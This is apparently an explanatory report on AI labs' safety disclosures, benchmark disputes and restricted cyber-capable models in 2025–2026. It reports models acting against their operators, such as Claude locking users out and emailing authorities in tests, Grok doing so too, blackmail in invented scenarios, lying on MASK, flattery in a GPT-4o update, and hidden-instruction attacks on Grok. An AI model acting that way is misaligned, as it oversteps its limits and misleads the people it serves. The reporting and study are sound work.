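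A model can also behave worse than its predecessor even if it isn't the most capable model on sale. Within two weeks of GPT-4.1's launch, Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, reported that it was more likely than GPT-4o to give malicious answers after being fine-tuned on insecure code. In May, OpenAI opened a web page with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page usefully covered standard tests, such as refusing harmful requests, but contained much less than a system card usually does.

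OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, at the start of February 2025, but didn't publish its safety report, called a system card, until about three weeks later. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it published the system card the same day. OpenAI therefore continued to publish safety reports for its main models, while reserving the right to decide which models counted.

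### Rivals criticise xAI

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after an older version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, the social network that Musk owns. Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to stop this and published the new ones.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", though he wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. He objected particularly to the missing system card, which left outsiders unsure what safety training Grok 4 had received. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called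 for more safeguards. He said other labs' release practices also had problems, but those labs at least tested their models and documented the findings.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether a safety report existed.

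Barak and Marks knew what to ask because their own companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran these tests and wrote these reports. They also had a stake in the dispute, since both companies competed with xAI for customers and researchers, and Musk was suing OpenAI. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier.

Anyone could check their main accusation, however, that xAI had not published a card, so it did not depend on their honesty. Readers would have had more reason to suspect their motives if they had claimed that Grok 4 was more dangerous than Claude or ChatGPT. By appealing to industry practice, they also gave outsiders a standard to use against OpenAI and Anthropic.

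### What the Grok 4 card revealed

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated six weeks after the launch, partly answered Marks's questions. It reported "expert-level biology capabilities". On a test of practical virology problems, Grok 4 answered 60% of questions correctly through the API and 71% through the website, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI responded by adding filters that blocked detailed help with critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. The tests had shown a need for more safeguards, and the public learned this only after using the model for weeks.

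The card did not show how safe Grok 4 was in July, because xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers" and did not say when it had added the filters. The card's date is that of its last update, so xAI could have posted an earlier version, but Nolan found no card on 17 July.

Criticism from Barak and Marks may have pushed xAI to publish its model card, though xAI did not say so. The company also had other reasons to publish. It had produced only a draft of the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and had missed its own May deadline for the final version. European law explains the timing at least as well as the criticism does. New EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, and xAI noted in the card that the versions it had tested were available in the EU.

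### Does candour get punished?

Labs can argue that publishing a detailed safety report causes them more trouble than publishing none. Anthropic experienced some of that trouble on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. Its researchers had put the model in invented situations where users were committing serious wrongdoing, such as falsifying drug trial results, and had given it tools such as email and told it to act boldly. In some of these tests, Claude locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

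Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the behaviour on X, and his wording led many readers to think it was a product feature. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, called it a massive betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only when testers gave Claude unusual freedom and instructions.

Some of the anger came from a misunderstanding, but the customers' concern was legitimate. A company that gives an AI system control of its email would want to know that the system might report the company to the police, especially if the system could misinterpret what it saw. The card disclosed this before customers found out by accident.

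Other companies' models behaved in similar ways. Theo Browne, a software developer, built a test called SnitchBench from the scenarios Anthropic had described and found that several rival models also contacted the authorities. In July he found that Grok 4 was the most likely to do so of any model he had tested. xAI had not yet published a model card for Grok 4, so its customers learned this from an outside developer. Anthropic had also tested leading models from several companies in June and found that most would sometimes use blackmail in extreme invented situations.

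This partly supports the objection, since Anthropic got worse headlines than companies whose models did the same thing. But the headlines do not seem to have hurt its business, as its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. Anthropic also did not become more secretive. It published a 232-page system card for Claude Opus 4.7 on the day it released the model in April 2026, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

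xAI eventually published a similar finding about its own model. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported that Grok occasionally acted against the people operating it when it had many tools and saw evidence of extreme harm, such as a plan to flood a village. It did so less often than Grok 4 had.

### Were later models documented on time?

Google's practice improved after the dispute. It published a model card and a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025, and a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its launch in February 2026. Both models launched as previews, so Google could have used the same excuse as before. Google had never accepted the lawmakers' definition of deployment, but it acted in line with that definition at both launches.

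xAI's record is less consistent. In the table below, the launch date for Grok 4.20 is the day developers got access, as given by AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*. The one for Grok 4.5 is from Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Model | Launch | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
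| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 28 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

In September 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX and trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.7. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) has two paragraphs on safety and does not link to a card, although the company may have published one separately.

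xAI now accepts that it should publish these documents. In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, it tells the public that it issues a detailed card for each of its frontier models. Since Grok 4 it has mostly done so, but it has not made a habit of having the card ready when a model goes on sale.

### What xAI's cards contain

A model card published on time can still tell readers little or make a weak result sound strong, as xAI's reporting on honesty shows. xAI uses MASK, a test with 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would help it, then asks separately what it believes, and counts a lie when the first answer contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering.

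xAI's safety framework permits a release if the model lies on fewer than half of the questions. xAI (2025) kept this limit when it revised the framework in December, a month after Grok 4.1 had come within one percentage point of it. The limit is very lenient, and it is also the only numerical one that xAI set for the risk of losing control of a model. MASK measures whether a model makes false statements under pressure, which is different from whether it would sabotage its developers' work or resist being shut down. xAI admitted that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, and said it planned to add other limits.

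Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the watchdog AI Lab Watch accused xAI of violating its safety policy by releasing a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, within days of publishing the policy in August 2025.

xAI's later model cards make its progress on honesty hard to follow. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK. It then stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role, and reported less than 1% for Grok 4.5 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6. The change is defensible, since saying something false while playing a role is not lying. But xAI did not rescore the older models, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour.

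The gap between numbers and text is more worrying in the Grok 4.20 card. xAI tested whether an attacker could take control of the model by hiding instructions in material it was working on, such as an email. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, at most 5% against Grok 4.1, and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI nevertheless wrote that its safety training had greatly improved the model's resistance to attack, and it did not discuss the increase. It may have tested the models with different safeguards, which would make the figures hard to compare.

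Readers could spot this problem only because xAI had published the figures. Publication also led xAI to correct itself. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that the results in earlier cards for refusing harmful requests came only from English prompts, although it had described a test in six languages. It revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publication to correct the results of four tests, including those for honesty and self-harm.

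The newer cards are longer, mainly because they include more about performance. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. It compares Grok's score of 80.4% on a hacking test, without safeguards, with 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused to do the tasks. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) replaced that zero with Anthropic's own figure for Opus without safeguards, 78.1%, which put Grok and Opus almost level.

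About 11 of the Grok 4.6 card's 40 pages cover safety. SpaceXAI named the outside companies that measured Grok's performance at programming, legal work and engineering. It said other outside evaluators had confirmed its findings on hacking but did not name those evaluators, so readers can't ask them what they tested or how long they had.

### Reporting becomes a legal duty

Bankston said in April 2025 that lawmakers would have to require safety reports if companies kept failing to publish them. California did so later that year with SB 53, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to advise him. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the vetoed bill, helped lead the group. Its June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener added the reporting rules to SB 53 the next month.

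Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The missing safety reports strengthened the argument for the law. But Wiener had introduced the bill before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and the law's reporting rules came more directly from the experts' report.

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that they must post basic information about a new or substantially modified model, including its intended uses and any restrictions, before releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish and follow a safety framework.

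A catastrophe under SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law's main duties therefore leave out much of what critics have looked for in model cards, such as bias and false statements. The law also relies on a computing threshold, although Newsom criticised that approach in his 2024 veto.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

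The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | New York RAISE Act |
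|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Strictest duties generally above 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety report | Public, by the time of release | To the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release | Public, much as in California |
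| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's fines can be much larger, but outside researchers see less information under its code. Developers send their full safety reports to officials and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce a serious risk. The Act does require a public summary of training data, which researchers had requested for years.

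SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 12 August as the date Grok 4.6 entered the EU market. Eight months earlier, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* had given the company no points for disclosure of how it acquired its data. SpaceXAI's summary uses broad categories, so readers still can't check whether a particular test question or book was in the training data.

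The laws mostly required what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. California's SB 53 had more effect on xAI. The company began its December 2025 framework by stating that it complied with the law, and it copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It also added a short description of its training data, citing another California law that required one.

### Alleged breaches

SB 53, which requires a report by the time a model is released, came into force before xAI released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. The cards for both models are dated after their launches, so they appear late. This does not prove a breach, because xAI could have posted the required information elsewhere, and outsiders do not know exactly how much computing it used to train each model.

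In the best-known accusation under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high risk for hacking, and the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by models at that risk level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

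Critics cannot take such a dispute to court themselves because only California's attorney general can enforce the law, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. It is unclear whether any developer has paid a fine for a late or missing report. Even the largest fine would be trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though a public finding that it had broken the law could do more damage.

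SB 53 punishes large developers that break their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that sets a strict limit on dangerous behaviour may have to delay a launch or risk a penalty, whereas xAI can comply with its honesty limit even if its model lies on 49% of the test.

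## 2025: Disputed test scores and a withdrawn ChatGPT update

Labs that publish little about a model's safety still publish its test scores. A launch announcement usually includes a table comparing the new model's results with its rivals' on benchmarks, which are sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming. Customers use the scores to choose a model, and journalists repeat them. The lab often runs the tests itself, so it can choose which results to report and which version of the model to test.

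In 2025, researchers disputed prominent test scores from OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in the company's own tests.

### How LMArena ranks models

The best-known independent ranking was Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisation behind it later renamed itself LMArena, and then Arena. Visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer or a tie. They keep asking new questions, so a lab can't simply train its model on the answers.

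Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and takes the chance that model A beats model B to be

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a 10-point lead raises it to only 51%. LMArena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, which lets it compare two models that have never been paired with each other but have been paired with the same opponents.

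The votes measure what visitors like, which may not be what is true or useful. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, became suspicious when a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin but did not perform as well in his own use. Claude 3.5, which he considered one of the best models for everyday work, ranked much lower.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, rose to second place on LMArena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes how the ranking confused users, who found Maverick worse than some models ranked below it. TechCrunch pointed out that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which was different from the one it published.

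Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental" but had not made clear that the score did not apply to the published weights. When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta could therefore say it had broken no rule.

LMArena sided with the critics. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the votes, with the questions and answers. According to The Decoder, these showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons.

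LMArena then tested the downloadable version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta's customisation had therefore won over voters without improving the published model.

Yann LeCun later confirmed much of the criticism. As he was leaving Meta, he said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was unhappy with how Meta ran its AI work and was starting his own company, so he had little reason to protect Meta. But his account fits the evidence LMArena had published nine months earlier.

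LMArena promised in April 2025 to change its policy so that this would not happen again. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 had no rule about customised models. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included one. A lab that wants a launch-day score for a model it has offered early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the model again.

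### Private tests before a launch

Three weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a more general criticism of the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, and collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that labs were testing under false names.

"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reported that Meta tested 27 private model versions there in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A lab could test many versions and publish only the highest score.

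This helps a lab even if all its versions are equally good, because a rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a rating is usually accurate to within 20 points. If a lab enters ten identical copies of a model, the best of them will score about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

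They also argued that the leaderboard gave big companies more training data. A lab that runs its own model for the site sees every question visitors ask that model, and the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures. A model trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a test called ArenaHard. With 70% Arena data it won 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

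Most of the lead researchers worked for Cohere, which sells language models. Cohere began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions also took part. Cohere's stake in the results is a reason to check the figures but does not make them wrong, and LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta and many other developers test models before release.

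### LMArena's answer

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied having a secret policy or favouring big labs. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine since January. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but no one could have learned from the rules that a competitor was testing 27 versions at once.

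LMArena also disputed the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues had claimed that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere in the paper they put the gain from 20 versions at about 50 points. Both figures came from simulations, and LMArena objected that the results depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. It calculated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain would disappear as people voted on the released model.

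LMArena was probably right about luck. It also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping labs find their best model is good. Llama 4 is a strong counterexample, because Meta's experimental version was better at winning votes. Fresh votes can correct a lucky score, but not the advantage of a model designed to please voters.

LMArena and the paper disagreed less than it seemed about open models' share of the data. LMArena complained that the paper put it at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%, but the lower figure covered only models with fully open code and data. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%. LMArena had a better objection to the training experiment, which measured gains on ArenaHard. That benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there need not mean an equal gain among human voters.

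The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version a lab tests | Labs still receive private results and can withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Labs may test several, with no stated number |
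| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models most often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every model removed from the site | A public list, which began in June 2025 |

LMArena also promised to mark a score as provisional if a lab had tested more than ten versions at once. It introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applied more widely than promised, to any model that a lab had tested anonymously before release, and it stays until enough people have voted on the public version.

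The critics therefore got more disclosure, and LMArena's reply makes clear that their paper led directly to these changes. They did not get their main request, which was to stop labs from hiding poor scores. Arena also backed away from a mid-2025 promise to publish all the votes behind its public ranking. By April 2026, it was promising only a fraction of its data.

### Who owned the mathematics test

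A similar dispute over access had begun a few months earlier with a test called FrontierMath. The research group Epoch AI had announced it in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems that no model could have seen in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

That day Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI had not previously disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor objected in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and that most had assumed only Epoch AI would use their work.

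Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments and admitted that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Several commenters replied that such an agreement would not cover the most valuable use of a hard test. A lab that can run the test at any time can try many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score, without training on the answers.

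Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems, hidden from OpenAI, that would let Epoch AI check the company's results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, then said this set was still in development. He believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet. The critics objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check the score and that the mathematicians had not known they were helping the company. They had no evidence that OpenAI had cheated.

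Epoch AI gave a full account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch AI had needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but its contract would have allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so the contract explains only part of Epoch AI's silence about the funding.

Epoch AI made two changes, which it described as a response to contributors' and researchers' concerns. It would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, and it would tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work. But OpenAI still owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions, and no other lab had the same access. Epoch AI also publishes a list of its larger donors. In March 2025 one of them, now called Coefficient Giving, provided $70,000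 for improvements to FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI.

### ChatGPT starts to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and most of them used this model. The updated model praised almost any idea and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat (2025) also reported complaints that it had supported delusions.

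OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the training method. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, together with other changes, had weakened the one that kept flattery in check.

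Llama 4 had a similar problem. Meta had tuned a model to win votes from LMArena's visitors, and OpenAI had tuned one partly on votes from its own users. Both models became better at pleasing people in a single exchange.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem or failed to stop it:

- Its standard tests of knowledge and behaviour gave good results, but none of them measured flattery.
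- It gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They had not been asked to look for flattery, and were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

Users objected to the update over the weekend, and researchers and former technology executives joined them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy. The critics were therefore holding OpenAI to its own standard.

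Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. On 29 April, Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

OpenAI took about as long to reverse the update as Meta had taken to withdraw its Galactica demo in 2022, but ChatGPT's users got back a version they had been happy with a week earlier. OpenAI said it acted on user feedback and its own monitoring, so the complaints mattered. It also had a commercial reason to listen to its customers.

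OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a longer account of its training and testing, which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In the longer account, OpenAI promised to change how it launched updates. Its later system cards give some evidence of whether it did.

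| Promise in May 2025 | Evidence in later system cards |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, but no separate section on it in an August 2026 card |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if users like the model | Results for several kinds of behaviour, but nothing to show that a bad one stopped a launch |
| Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations | Comparisons of updated models with earlier versions, including some worse results |
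| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Too little detail to tell |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the strongest evidence. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to do well on that measure. But OpenAI also checked real conversations during early trials and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

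OpenAI also began to document smaller changes. In October 2025 it published tests comparing ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October. The tests included a new one for emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the chatbot for support. This was one of the dangers OpenAI had associated with flattery.

OpenAI's August 2026 card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers another update to ChatGPT's everyday models and gives separate results for versions from May and June. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages followed OpenAI's rules, down from 96.7% for the June version. OpenAI acknowledged that the fall was statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad responses during trials with real users.

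This resembles the choice OpenAI regretted in 2025, when it trusted a user trial over a warning from elsewhere. But the 2026 trial gave much better evidence, because OpenAI looked for harmful answers, whereas in 2025 it had looked mainly at whether people liked the model. OpenAI also kept its promise to disclose more by telling the public about the conflicting results, though outsiders still can't tell what result would make it cancel a launch.

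### One lab's promise and a rule for every lab

OpenAI's promises apply only to OpenAI, which also decides whether it has kept them. Google and Anthropic made no promises when OpenAI withdrew its update. A change to Arena's policy, by contrast, affects every lab that wants a place in its ranking, including labs that nobody has criticised. Arena also penalises labs that break its rule on identical models by removing them from the ranking.

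A leaderboard can also add tests without the labs first agreeing on a common one. In October 2026, Arena introduced a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

But Arena also depends on the labs. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue was $100 million, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Investors valued it at $3.1 billion that October. Before it started this business, Arena had already declined to make labs publish all their private scores, so the revenue does not explain that decision, though it does give Arena a reason not to reconsider.

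Arena's rules apply only to its own website, so labs can still present other scores however they like. In one week around the start of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that the published programming scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubted this ranking because labs often gave very little information about the instructions, tools and number of attempts behind each score.

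## Spring and summer 2026: Models offered only to selected users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published record programming scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plans to sell to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Organisations that maintain important software would get it first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

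OpenAI had started vetting users for security work two months earlier, on different terms. Researchers were soon arguing about whether a lab that calls its own model dangerous is being careful or seeking publicity. They had argued about the same question over GPT-2 in 2019, but this time both sides had much better evidence.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, the network-equipment maker Cisco, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it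 would charge $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million the model generated. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic described only flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, so that it could later prove it had known the details in April.

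Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The company published a 244-page system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described as its first for a model it was not selling. Anthropic said its own safety framework did not require it to restrict the model.

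Anthropic intended to offer similar models to everyone once it could block their most dangerous uses. It planned to try the new safeguards first on a less capable model.

### OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. OpenAI's ordinary models refused some requests that a security professional might legitimately make, because a criminal might make the same ones. Users who proved their identity would get fewer refusals. They still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or run destructive tests without permission.

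On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to use objective criteria and, increasingly, automated checks.

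Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The difference from Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI's wording suggests, because OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted, and it still chose the criteria. The clearer difference was that anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.4, whereas Anthropic offered the public no version of Mythos Preview.

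### The British tests

The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos Preview before its launch. In some tests, the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tests before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

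The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, no one was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack small, poorly protected companies, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

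The software developer Willison (2026) thought the evaluation supported Anthropic's claims. The evaluation was the strongest support for the restriction, because AISI had no product to sell and many organisations run small, badly protected networks.

But AISI's next evaluation supported the sceptics' case. By the end of April OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, and AISI found its hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed this out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also taken over the simulated network, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

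Even so, GPT-5.5's release did not give everyone all the abilities that Anthropic was withholding. OpenAI kept safeguards on the public model and said it relaxed them for approved defenders. An anonymous user might therefore have found it much harder to get the model to carry out an attack than the test scores suggest.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that uses various AI models to find and fix software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

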